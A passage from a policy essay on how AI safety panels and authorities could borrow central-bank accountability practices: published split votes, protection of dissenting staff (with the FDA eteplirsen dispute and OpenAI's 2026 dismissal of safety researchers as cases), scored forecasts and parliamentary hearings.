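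More dissent does not always mean more independent judgement. Miran joined the Fed in September 2025 while on unpaid leave from his job as President Trump's chief economic adviser, and he dissented in favour of the lower rates that Trump had demanded. He may have believed his argument, but because the Fed publishes names, readers could compare his votes with the president's demands. An Australian-style count would have included his vote without naming him.

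### The gap between the votes and the decision

Votes also carry information about the future. In 2004 the economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen tested this on the MPC's early record, using a simple measure:

gap_t = (1/N) · Σ r_jt − r_t

Here r_jt is the interest rate that member j voted for at meeting t, N is the number of members voting, and r_t is the rate the committee chose. The gap is the average rate members voted for minus r_t. On a committee of nine, the gap is zero if everyone agrees. If four of the nine vote for a rate 0.25 percentage points lower, the gap is −0.11 points.

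She then asked whether the gap helped to predict what the committee did next. In simplified form, the test was

r_(t+1) − r_t = a + b·gap_t + c·m_t + e_t

where m_t is the change that market interest rates already implied, e_t is the part left unexplained, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from the data. If b is positive, a committee whose minority wants higher rates tends to raise them later. She found that it was, even after she had allowed for what the markets expected. The likely reason is that some members read the evidence sooner than others, and the majority comes round as more of it arrives.

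The MPC's recent votes show the measure working and failing. The figures in the table follow from the published counts.

| MPC meeting | Decision | Votes for something else | Gap, in percentage points | Next change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Hold at 4% | 4 for a cut | −0.11 | Cut |
| February 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | 4 for a cut | −0.11 | Rise |
| April 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | 1 for a rise | +0.03 | Rise |
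| June 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | 2 for a rise | +0.06 | Rise |
| Last meeting before November 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | 3 for a rise | +0.08 | Rise |
| November 2026 | Rise to 4% | 1 for a larger rise | +0.03 | Not yet known |

The Bank of England's 5-4 vote to hold rates in February was much closer than economists had expected, and The Business Times' *Bank of England holds rates after narrow 5-4 vote, signals reduction ahead* suggested that investors might bring forward their bets on a cut. The conflict in the Middle East then pushed up energy prices, and the Bank did not cut. By April Huw Pill, its chief economist, was voting alone for a rise (ActionForex's *BoE Holds at 3.75% as Pill Dissent for Hike*). Support for a rise later grew to three of the nine members, and in November eight voted for the increase that passed, as Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since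 2023*. The ninth, Catherine Mann, wanted a half-point rise, according to Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026). The split votes between April and November correctly indicated the direction of rates for months, but February's did not, because no member had foreseen the energy shock.

The gap can also mislead when members disagree about something other than the rate. Four FOMC members dissented in April 2026. Only Miran wanted a different rate, and he wanted a lower one, so the gap pointed slightly towards a cut. The other three objected to a sentence hinting at future cuts, and they were the better guide, because the Fed's next move was a rise. Readers could tell these objections apart only because the Fed gave each dissenter's reason along with the vote.

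### What a split vote would reveal about the next launch

A safety panel could produce a similar signal. Suppose it scores a delay as 0, a limited release as 1 and a full release as 2. The seven-member panel approves a limited release, but two members vote for a delay. The average vote is 5/7, or 0.71, so the gap between the average and the decision is −0.29. Customers, rivals and the company itself would learn that the model passed with some difficulty, and that a more capable successor with the same safeguards might well not pass. If the two had voted for a full release instead, the gap would be +0.29, and outsiders could expect looser limits next time.

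The numbers are cruder than the Bank's. A quarter of a point is the same size at any interest rate, but there is no way to show that the step from delay to limited release equals the step from limited to full release. The MPC also votes on the same interest rate eight times a year, whereas each launch vote concerns a different model. The gap would help to predict the next decision only if the panel applied the same standard to both models, which is another reason to state the standard in words.

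A second condition comes from a 2012 study by the economists Roman Horváth, Kateřina Šmídková and Jan Zápotocký, which found that voting records in five countries, including Britain, Sweden and Poland, helped to predict interest rates. In their model, this works only if members form their views fairly independently, since members who copy the chair add no information beyond the chair's vote. This could be a problem for a committee like the SSC, which seems to learn about each model mainly from company staff. Its members could vote unanimously because they had all heard the same briefing.

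The public needs to know the vote count, what the minority would have done instead, and why, all of which can be published without names. In July 2025 the Australian board published only the count on the day. Names let readers follow one member's thinking from case to case, as Bailey's paragraph did, but a company could also use them to decide which member to lobby before its next launch. If a panel had voted four to three against its model, the company would need to win over only one person.

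### When the experts on the staff disagree

Committee members often know less about a model than the staff who tested it, but those staff have no vote. A unanimous vote can hide serious disagreement among the staff. A launch decision therefore counts as contested if either the members or the expert staff disagreed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had such a dispute in public in 2016. Sarepta Therapeutics had applied to sell eteplirsen, a drug for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which the body fails to make a muscle protein called dystrophin. After about three and a half years of treatment, the 12 patients in the main trial had dystrophin levels averaging a little under 1% of normal. The law allows early approval if a drug has an effect that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, so the dispute was over whether so little dystrophin could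 help anyone. Outside advisers voted seven to six against early approval.

Ellis Unger, who ran the FDA office responsible for the drug, agreed with them and called eteplirsen a "scientifically elegant placebo". Janet Woodcock, the head of the agency's drug centre, overruled him. She argued that even small increases might matter in this disease and that the law gave the agency room for judgement. Unger appealed. A review board examined the dispute and reported to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who left Woodcock's decision in place. The FDA approved the drug that September and published the memos from both sides, the board's report and Califf's decision.

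The unflattering report questioned how early Woodcock had become involved and recorded her remark that the company "needed to be capitalized", meaning that it needed investors' money. Supporters of the approval therefore had to answer criticism in the agency's own records. Anthem, a large insurer, soon refused to pay for the drug because it saw too little evidence of benefit. The FDA also required a further trial to confirm that eteplirsen helped patients, and the company missed the original 2021 deadline. Unger kept his job for several more years after being overruled.

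A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish its file on each newly approved type of drug, including a summary of disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. Managers may not alter a scientist's finished review, and a senior official who disagrees with it must write a separate one. The file names the staff who took part in the decision only if they consent. Each of these rules would work equally well for the people who test AI models.

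### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed the White House accord, which promises an outside auditor. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article, stresses this timing, though its writers campaign for AI whistleblowers.

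A week later the three published a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and another OpenAI advisory body. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they believed they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that the company was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. They said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive message through access to an executive's email that the IT department had failed to remove, and had reported it within minutes. Their main complaint was that colleagues could no longer tell which conduct might get them dismissed.

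Korbak added that OpenAI had given him its reason only verbally and without details. The stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that researchers were losing the ability to follow what AI agents are thinking (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post).

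The company's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed in full. They wrote that an internal investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information, that the breach went "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not describe the breach, because the company generally keeps employment matters private. Press reports later gave a possible explanation. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found self-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the outside safety group Redwood Research.

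On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman to ask what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed others for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and sought a promise that it would not dismiss staff for sharing safety information. Their letter cited a press report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests, months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. OpenAI's earlier answer to Casar had left out these warnings, according to Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*.

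Outsiders cannot decide between the two accounts. The reported chats count somewhat against the researchers, because deleting messages makes it harder to show that they shared nothing improper. The company weakened its own case by asking the public to accept a finding that it would not describe. One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR, has not come true so far. METR was among the four organisations OpenAI admitted in November.

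The procedure differed sharply from the FDA's. At the FDA, Unger's objection went to a review board that had no part in the original decision, and the commissioner answered it in writing. At OpenAI, the three researchers addressed the committee that oversees safety, but the published reply came from the company's research leaders. There is no public sign that the SSC examined the case. In a similar case in 2024, the company reportedly dismissed two other safety researchers for allegedly leaking information, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted at the time.

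### Protecting the dissenter

In October 2026, Lisa Cook voted for higher rates while the president, who wanted lower ones, was trying to dismiss her. The White House had scheduled a hearing on allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies (Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision*). She could vote as she did because the Supreme Court had let her keep her seat. Members of a safety panel need the same formal protection. A single fixed term would also help, since a member who cannot be reappointed has no reason to please whoever makes the appointments.

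Staff are harder to protect, because they have contracts rather than terms of office, and an employer must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. Safety researchers also have to discuss secret matters with outsiders to do their jobs well. A company that wants to get rid of a critic can often find a message that broke a rule, and a critic who did break a rule can claim that the company is punishing her for her views.

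Written rules would leave less room for both. A company could specify which outside organisations staff may talk to, through which channels, and what information they may share, which is close to what the three researchers asked for in their letter. It could also let any expert who worked on a model file a signed objection before launch, which managers may answer but not edit. The company could still dismiss her, but if it did so within, say, two years, it would have to give its reasons and evidence in writing to a reviewer outside management, such as the SSC or a regulator. Under this rule, the reviewer would have received the evidence that OpenAI declined to publish in the case of the three researchers.

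Dissent is common on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which protects members who vote against the Governor. On a committee that has not recorded a dissent in years, the first one makes news, and the dissenter has to be prepared for that. A new AI safety panel could hold separate written votes on every case from the start, including the easy ones, so that members get used to disagreeing over small things.

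### Keeping dissent from becoming a performance

A protected dissenter can also abuse her position. She risks little by voting against the majority when the decision will pass anyway, and her dissent can win the attention of a future employer, a campaign or a president. Not publishing individual votes did not prevent this at the European Central Bank, since a governor who wanted his objection known could tell reporters.

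The MPC's format reduces the temptation to dissent for attention. Every member writes a paragraph, so a dissenter gets no more space than anyone else, and all the paragraphs come out with the decision. The Fed's practice gives dissenters more opportunity to attract attention, because only they have an occasion to publish their own statements, which can appear days later when journalists are looking for a new story.

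Schmid's statement was useful because he wrote what he would have done instead and which harm he feared, so a reader could later check whether the harm occurred. A launch panel could require the same of every dissent. A member could not then write only that "the safeguards are inadequate." She would have to write something like "I would have delayed the release until the safeguard held for a month against paid attackers, because I expect criminals to break it within three months," which includes a prediction that could be proved wrong.

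Over time, published dissents show how often each member's warnings were right. Readers will stop paying attention to a member who wrongly predicts disaster at every launch, but they will listen when a member who has objected only twice in five years, and was right both times, objects again. They can make these judgments only if the panel eventually publishes the dissenters' names.

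## Regular reports, checkable forecasts and their effect on credibility

A dissenting member who makes a prediction gives readers something to check later. A whole body can do the same on a fixed schedule, as the Bank of England has for more than thirty years. In 1993 it became the first large central bank to publish an inflation report. The government still set interest rates then and had adopted an inflation target only a few months earlier.

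### A forecast with a range around it

The Bank now calls this quarterly document the Monetary Policy Report. It usually includes a forecast for the next three years and the assumptions behind it, which a statement of a few paragraphs would leave out. For example, staff assume that interest rates will follow the path investors expect, energy prices will follow the futures markets, and the government will keep to its announced tax and spending plans.

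From February 1996 the Bank also showed a range around its forecast, in a fan chart. A line showing past inflation opens at the present into shaded bands that widen with time. The Bank expected nine outcomes in ten to fall inside the fan, and could tilt it upwards or downwards if it thought the risks were lopsided.

A forecast given as a range can also be checked. Suppose the Bank expected inflation to fall outside the fan in two of the next 20 quarters, and it did so in five. If the range were right and the quarters were independent, five or more misses would happen only about 4% of the time. But one shock can cause several misses in a row, so a fair critic would want more than five years of results before calling the fan too narrow.

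### Marking the Bank's forecasts

In January 2026 the Bank began a regular series of reports marking its own forecasts. Its staff measured the typical size of an error with

RMSE = √[(1/N) · Σ (f − x)²]

where f is a forecast, x is what happened and N is the number of forecasts. Squaring the errors makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The table shows the results for inflation from the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026).

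| Inflation forecasts | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, 2015–19 (percentage points) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Typical error, 2022–25 (percentage points) | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Outside forecasters' error as a multiple of the Bank's, 2015–25 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The third row makes the second less damning. Outside forecasters did no better than the Bank, and neither did a simple statistical model that predicts inflation from its past values. Laura Coroneo, an economist at the University of York, also found in *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) that the Bank's inflation forecasts stayed accurate by the usual benchmarks.

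The staff slightly overstated their results in concluding that none of the alternatives would have forecast better than the Bank. The simple model's errors on unemployment were about 70% smaller than the Bank's for the current quarter and 20% smaller a year ahead. The staff discuss this weakness in the Bank's forecasts later in the same document, and partly blame repeated changes to the end date of the pandemic furlough scheme.

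A forecast that rests on assumptions is harder to judge. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. When staff reran their models with actual energy prices, those prices explained about half the error, and other global factors explained most of the rest. In *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, compares calling this a failure to marking students against the wrong week's answers, since nobody knew that Russia would invade Ukraine.

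That defence covers only the peak. For some time after 2022 the Bank's forecasts of inflation and wages kept turning out too low, and the staff could not attribute this to energy prices. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that the Bank reacted too slowly. They show that a run of growing errors in the same direction contained enough information to correct the forecast. Critics could hardly make such a precise complaint about a bank that published no forecasts.

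An authority that publicly assesses its own forecasts risks bad press. When the Bank of England wrote that some of its forecasts had proved "repeatedly too low", Eastern Eye ran the harsher headline *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts*. An authority that expects such headlines will be tempted to make fewer forecasts, or vaguer ones.

Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, argued in his foreword that outsiders should judge the MPC by whether it sets good policy to meet the inflation target, and that forecasts are only a means to that end. This is reasonable for a central bank, but an AI safety authority has no equivalent target, so outsiders would have to judge it more by its forecasts.

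### A letter when the target is missed

Since 1997 the MPC's remit has required the Governor to explain large misses in an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister. The letter is required when inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England*, it must cover why inflation moved, what the committee is doing, how long inflation will take to return to target, and what trade-off the committee has made between inflation and output. If inflation is still out of range three months later, the Governor writes again.

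The rule applies when inflation is too low as well as when it is too high. Inflation of 0.2% triggered a letter in September 2020 (HM Treasury, *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor*, 2020). A year later, inflation of 3.2% triggered another, and the then Chancellor's reply noted the committee's forecast that the rise would be temporary (HM Treasury, *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor*, 2021). Inflation reached 10.1% in July 2022, prompting a letter to a new Chancellor that September (HM Treasury, 2022). The 2021 letters had already put the mistaken forecast on record under the names of the Governor and the previous Chancellor.

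In his letter of 30 April 2026, Bailey (2026) was precise about past inflation. It had reached 3.3% in March, 0.3 points higher than the Bank had expected in February, mainly because the conflict in the Middle East had raised the price of motor fuel. He was much vaguer about the future. Under the remit, the letter should give the period over which inflation will return to target, and he wrote "the medium term". A compulsory letter makes the body give an answer, but somebody still has to press it to be more precise.

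### What Bernanke found

In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing board, the Court, commissioned Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's forecasting, and his review came out in April 2024. According to Hellenic Shipping News' *Bank of England must fix forecasts and technology*, he thought the failure to foresee the surge in inflation was "probably inevitable" and found that other large central banks had made similar errors.

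He was much harder on the Bank's tools. Its forecasting software was out of date, and its main economic model, COMPASS, made it hard for staff to work out what would happen under different assumptions. Staff usually built each forecast by adjusting the previous one, which could hide deeper faults. Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* described the result as such a thorough mix of staff and committee members' views that possibly nobody believed in it.

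Outsiders had been able to measure the Bank of England's forecast errors for decades, but they could not see the process and tools that produced them. Even a reviewer with access can misjudge these. In 2012 the Bank's *Review of the Monetary Policy Committee's Forecasting Capability*, by David Stockton, a former head of research at the Federal Reserve, found them fundamentally sound, with some weaknesses. An AI authority would need both kinds of check, with published forecasts in every report and an independent examination of its testing methods every few years.

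The Bank accepted all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. Its report evaluating its own forecasts is one result, and the staff also improved how their models handle energy prices. Other changes make it harder to hold the committee to a forecast. The published forecast used to represent the MPC's "best collective judgement". It is now a staff proposal that a majority of members accept as a reasonable baseline, so a member can disown it more easily.

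Bernanke also wanted the Bank to drop the fan chart, which he thought had weak foundations and drew little public attention. He wanted it to publish alternative scenarios instead, to help readers see what risks the committee was guarding against. In Aikman and Barwell's collection *The Bernanke Review*, David Aikman of King's College London pointed out that anyone can test over time whether inflation falls inside the fan as often as it should, but that it is unclear how to test a scenario. If the Bank describes what would happen after a large rise in energy prices and no such rise occurs, its description cannot turn out wrong.

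In April 2026, with energy supplies disrupted, the MPC published three scenarios and no central forecast beyond the next six months. The April letter to the Chancellor gave staff projections for the second and third quarters of 2026, but no single forecast for later years that anyone could check against outcomes. Two months later, Taylor reconstructed the missing forecast in a speech. He also defended the fan chart, arguing that omitting the range does not remove the uncertainty and may give readers a false impression of precision.

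### Does openness make a central bank believed?

Economists need a measure of openness before they can tell whether all this publication makes a central bank's promise of low inflation more credible. Geraats (2008), in *Trends in Monetary Policy Transparency*, distinguished two approaches. One, which she associated with a 2008 survey by Alan Blinder, Michael Ehrmann, Marcel Fratzscher and colleagues, looks at how financial markets react, since a central bank's decisions should seldom surprise investors who understand it well. The other counts what the bank discloses.

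Eijffinger and Geraats's index takes the second approach, and later researchers have extended it. Researchers score each bank 0, ½ or 1 on each question, counting only information that is freely available in English, and add up the scores without weighting them. The latest edition, in *Trends in Monetary Policy Transparency Around the World* (Dincer, Eichengreen and Geraats, 2022), covers 112 central banks from 1998 to 2019. It shows that openness rose in rich and poor countries alike, and that the share of banks publishing numerical forecasts grew from under 10% to more than 60%. Between 2015 and 2019, 41 banks raised their scores and only six lowered them, mostly by publishing later or less often.

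An index like this gives credit for disclosure whether or not it is useful. One question is whether the bank hints at its next move, so the Federal Reserve would lose marks for ending its hints this year, although Warsh considers the change an improvement. A bank could also score well even if its forecasts were always wrong.

Geraats (2009) found that average inflation fell after central banks became more open, but also that countries with higher inflation had increased their openness more. Unusually high inflation tends to come down anyway, and governments fighting it usually change several things at once, such as the central bank's independence and its target. The fall in inflation is therefore weak evidence that openness caused it.

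Dincer and Eichengreen (2009), in *Central Bank Transparency*, tried to isolate the effect of openness. Calm inflation may itself make a bank more willing to publish, so a simple comparison could mistake the effect for the cause. They used political conditions, such as democracy and stable institutions, to predict how open each central bank would be. In simplified form, the method has two steps:

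T = a + b·P + u

V = c + d·T̂ + e

P stands for political conditions, T for the openness score, T̂ for the part of T that P predicts, and V for how much inflation varies. The terms u and e are what remains unexplained, and a, b, c and d are estimated from the data. A negative d means that openness goes with steadier inflation, which is what the study found. It found no such link between openness and how long inflation persists after a shock.

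The method is valid only if politics affects inflation solely through the central bank's openness. This is hard to believe, because stable democracies probably also manage their budgets better, which steadies inflation. The result is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it does not settle whether openness itself steadies inflation.

Private forecasts offer another test, because outside forecasters should disagree less if a central bank publishes its assumptions and they all start from the same information. But a narrow spread can also mean that they are copying the bank. In the UK, the average outside forecast was about as inaccurate as the Bank of England's over the past decade, so readers who were reassured by the forecasters' agreement in 2021 would have been misled.

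The most valuable effect would be anchored expectations, meaning that people still expect inflation to be near the target in five or ten years, whatever it does this year. Workers then have less reason to demand large pay rises after prices jump, and the jump fades. The Bank probably relied too much on this effect during the inflation surge, according to the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review*. Bernanke told the Bank to stop assuming that long-term expectations always stay anchored.

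The inflation surge of 2021–23 weakened the case that openness keeps inflation low. The studies above used earlier data, from a period when inflation was calm in much of the world and openness was rising, so the two would have moved together even if neither caused the other. The Bank of England had been among the highest scorers in the original index and still faced inflation above 11%, though nobody can know how inflation would have behaved if the Bank had been more secretive. Openness did have a benefit during the surge that doesn't depend on its effect on expectations, because published forecasts exposed a large failure quickly and gave Bernanke a record to work from.

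### Forecasts an AI authority could make

AI companies' risk reports may call a danger "very low", which is too vague to score for accuracy. An AI authority could publish a report every six months with numerical forecasts of events that outsiders can observe.

Some events need careful definition before an authority can forecast them. An authority might forecast when a model will cross a named capability threshold, such as the ability to break into well-protected systems without human guidance. Developers often decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra, so the forecast should name the outside tester whose finding will count. The number of safeguard failures found after release depends on how hard people look, and a cash prize could double the count. The authority would therefore have to fix the amount of testing in advance, for example 500 hours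 by two paid teams. The result of a later outside test is the least ambiguous thing to forecast, because another laboratory can repeat the authority's own test.

For yes-or-no events, the usual measure is the Brier score:

B = (1/N) · Σ (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It is the Bank's error measure applied to probabilities, without the square root. Zero is perfect, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table works through four invented forecasts made in January and marked in December.

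| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses the cyberattack threshold by 30 June | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Paid testers find more than five ways round model A's safeguards | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| An outside laboratory repeats the authority's test of model A and gets the same pass | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| A developer withdraws a released model for safety reasons | 10% | No | 0.01 |

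The squared errors add up to 0.75, so the score is 0.75/4, or about 0.19, which is better than always saying 50%. If independent forecasters had answered the same questions on the same day with 60%, 50%, 80% and 10%, their score would be about 0.12, which is clearly better than the authority's. Almost all of the authority's error came from its forecast on model A's safeguards, and a legislator would want to know whether it had been just as confident about other models. Four forecasts are too few to show who has more skill, but a pattern over several years would be meaningful.

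The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster really believes that an event has probability q but publishes p, her expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event has probability q but publishes p expects to score q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on the published forecast, and the second is smallest when p equals q. An authority that believed a safeguard had a 30% chance of failing but announced 10% to reassure the public would expect a worse score, 0.25 instead of 0.21.

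Forecasts can also change what they predict. If the authority publishes a 60% chance that a safeguard will fail, the developer may strengthen it, and the forecast will then look too pessimistic because it prompted the change. The Bank has a similar difficulty when it raises interest rates in response to its own forecast. An AI authority could make such forecasts conditional on release with the existing safeguards, and cancel them if the developer changed anything. It should also publish how many it had cancelled, since it might otherwise drop the ones that seemed likely to prove wrong.

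A law should require an authority to mark its own forecasts and publish the results, because it will least want to publish them when they are bad. A 2011 Act requires the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the UK's public finances, to present an evaluation of its forecasts to Parliament. The office's latest evaluation, *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), attributes much of the forecast error for 2024–25 to unexpected shocks, above all the energy shock of 2022.

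The same law could copy the open letter. If safeguard failures exceeded the authority's published range, its head would have to write to the legislature within a month to explain the miss and what the authority was changing. The head would also have to write if failures fell below the range, since the authority might then be demanding unnecessary delays.

### What a good score would prove

Credibility helps a central bank because people set prices and wages by what they expect. Public confidence in an AI authority does not make a dangerous model safer. The closest parallel is that developers may strengthen their safeguards before applying if they expect the authority to refuse weak ones. This would depend on the authority applying its standard consistently, and outsiders could look for the effect in the share of models that pass at the first attempt.

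The more useful part of the central banks' experience is the track record. The chance that a model causes a catastrophe can be split into steps:

P(catastrophe) = P(capable) × P(safeguard fails | capable) × P(catastrophe | capable and safeguard fails)

Outsiders can score forecasts of models crossing thresholds and of safeguards failing, because both happen in public. If an authority has forecast both well for years, a company that disputes a refusal will find it harder to claim that the authority exaggerates what models can do or how easily their safeguards break.

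The third step has no such record, and scoring forecasts of it would not help much. When a catastrophe does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001, a difference too small to notice in an average. Evidence from releases would also accumulate too slowly. If every release carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, 100 releases would still have a 37% chance of passing without one, against 90% if the risk were 0.1%. The authority should therefore publish its estimate of the third step separately, as a judgement with reasons, so that readers do not assume it is as accurate as the authority's forecasts of the other two.

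## Answering questions from legislators

An authority that writes its own reports and forecasts also chooses what they cover. In a hearing, legislators choose the subject, which may be one the authority would have preferred not to mention, and they can ask again if the answer is poor.

For example, the Treasury has never published the deed of indemnity, the contract in which it promised to cover the Bank of England's losses on the government bonds the Bank bought. The Economic Affairs Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, recommended publishing the deed, and the Governor told the committee that publishing it would not excite people. In the debate reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate* (2024), a minister said the government still refused. The committee had drawn attention to a document not included in the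 Bank's own reports, but had no power to make the government release it.

### Three ways to question a central bank

In the UK, the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons questions the Bank about its quarterly report. The Governor attends with several other MPC members, who take turns. Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor, gave evidence to Parliament in September and December 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Clare Lombardelli*. MPs can ask her to defend her own vote and can compare her reasons with those of the other members present.

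The chair of the US Federal Reserve testifies to Congress twice a year on the Fed's monetary policy report, appearing separately before a House committee and a Senate committee. No other member of the FOMC attends. At the next regular hearing, members of Congress who want to know why Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack dissented in October 2026 will have to ask the chair, Warsh, who voted with the majority.

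The ECB's president answers questions from a committee of the European Parliament four times a year, at a hearing called the Monetary Dialogue. The EU treaties require only an annual report and an appearance to discuss it. *Oversight, Accountability, or Influence?* (Kreppel and Tomasi, 2025) describes how the Parliament wrote the quarterly hearings into its own rules, and how successive presidents have attended nearly all of them since 1999. Most hearings last two hours, with questions of one to three minutes and short replies. A panel of outside economists prepares the members. A preparatory meeting took place the day before the dialogue of 26 February 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Monetary policy*.

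### How much of the questioning concerns the mandate

The most detailed comparison of British and American hearings is *The accountability gap* (Schonhardt-Bailey, Dann and Chapman, 2022), which analyses the transcripts of ten British and twelve American hearings on monetary policy from 2006 to 2009, before and during the financial crisis. Software grouped passages that used similar words into themes, and the researchers then checked whether legislators and central bankers used vocabulary from the same themes.

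| | Treasury Committee | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members (approximate) | 11–13 | 70 | 21–24 |
| Share of classified text about inflation | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Share about procedure and courtesies | No such theme | 25% | 31% |
| Share of the talking done by central bankers | 72% | 43% | 47% |

In the British hearings, MPs and MPC members both spoke on every theme. In the American hearings, Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, used language that had little in common with his questioners', and the researchers concluded that the two sides talked past each other. Most earlier work on legislatures would have predicted the opposite, because party discipline is usually stronger in parliamentary systems.

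Two coders also read a random sample of 119 exchanges between a legislator and the head of the central bank. They scored each from 0 to 4 on several scales, one of which measured whether the legislator asked questions relevant to monetary policy and followed them up. On that scale, the British Treasury Committee scored 3.5 or more every year. The two American committees scored between 1.75 and 2.83 in 2006 and 2007, then came close to the British level in 2008 and 2009, once they had an urgent crisis to ask about.

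Partisanship explains less of the gap than one might expect. It was almost absent from the Treasury Committee, and in the House, the most partisan of the three, its average score was only about 1 out of 4 before falling in 2009. American legislators lost more time thanking one another and telling stories about their districts.

Congress's questions improved during the crisis even though Bernanke testified alone throughout. The drawback of chair-only testimony was that Congress heard one person's account of a committee decision, whereas MPs could put a technical question to the person who knew most about it and bring out differences among the MPC's members.

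The scores probably make Congress look somewhat worse than it was. The Fed supervised banks in those years and the Bank of England did not, so a question about bank regulation could be relevant to the Fed's job but still be scored as straying from monetary policy. The coders also disagreed more often about the House exchanges, where their initial scores differed in 14% to 23% of cases in a given year, compared with less than 6% for the Treasury Committee.

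A broader study reached a more favourable verdict on all three. Fraccaroli, Giovannini and Jamet (2020), in *Central banks in parliaments*, counted the words related to price stability in 211 transcripts from about two decades and estimated, in simplified form,

Y = α + δ·O + λ·|π − π*| + controls + e

Y is the share of a hearing's words that concern price stability, and |π − π*| is the distance between inflation and the target. O is 1 for the Bank of England and the ECB, whose main objective is price stability, and 0 for the Fed, which must also promote employment. The bank's objective mattered most for the subject of a hearing, and the three researchers judged the hearings fit for purpose. But O only separates the Fed from the other two banks, so the estimate of δ may partly reflect other lasting differences between American and European hearings, such as the time spent on courtesies. A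 word count also can't show whether a question about inflation was searching or soft.

The published version of *Central Banks in Parliaments* (Fraccaroli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2023) added that legislators react more when inflation is above target than when it is below. An AI authority should likewise expect legislators to summon it after a harmful release, but few of them to ask about a model it delayed for no good reason.

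### "What", "why" and "should"

Kreppel and Tomasi sort the questions in the Monetary Dialogue into "what" questions, which ask for facts; "why" questions, which ask the bank to justify itself; and "should" questions, which press it to do something. They count only "why" questions as holding the bank to account, which fits Bovens's definition of accountability.

By a similar standard, the European Parliament does better than its reputation suggests. Earlier researchers had complained that its members often asked about matters outside the ECB's mandate, and many treated Congress as the model. *Is the grass really greener on the other side?* (Akbik, 2025) compared 1,014 questions put to the ECB and the Federal Reserve between March 2020 and March 2022, when both were responding to the pandemic. Members of Congress asked far more questions and followed them up more often, but mostly asked for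 information. Members of the European Parliament more often asked for a justification or a change of priorities, for example on climate change, and the ECB spent much of its time defending its decisions. Akbik concluded that the ECB faced the higher standard of accountability.

That conclusion depends on "why" questions being more demanding than "what" questions, which is reasonable for a central bank that already publishes its decisions, data and forecasts. For a body that publishes almost nothing, a "what" question can be harder to answer. For example, nobody could usefully ask why OpenAI's SSC had delayed models until they knew it had.

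The subject of a hearing also affects its quality. Geddes (2023), in *Book Review*, summarises Schonhardt-Bailey's later book on British committees, which found that hearings on tax and spending were arguably poorer than those on interest rates or financial stability. Schonhardt-Bailey explains that tax and spending decide more directly who gets what. A launch decision affects everyone's safety, but it also gives money and market share to particular companies, so hearings about it may be worse than the MPC's. The same book found the Commons better at holding witnesses to account and the Lords better at reasoned discussion, so a country with two chambers might hold hearings in both.

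### When the evidence is secret

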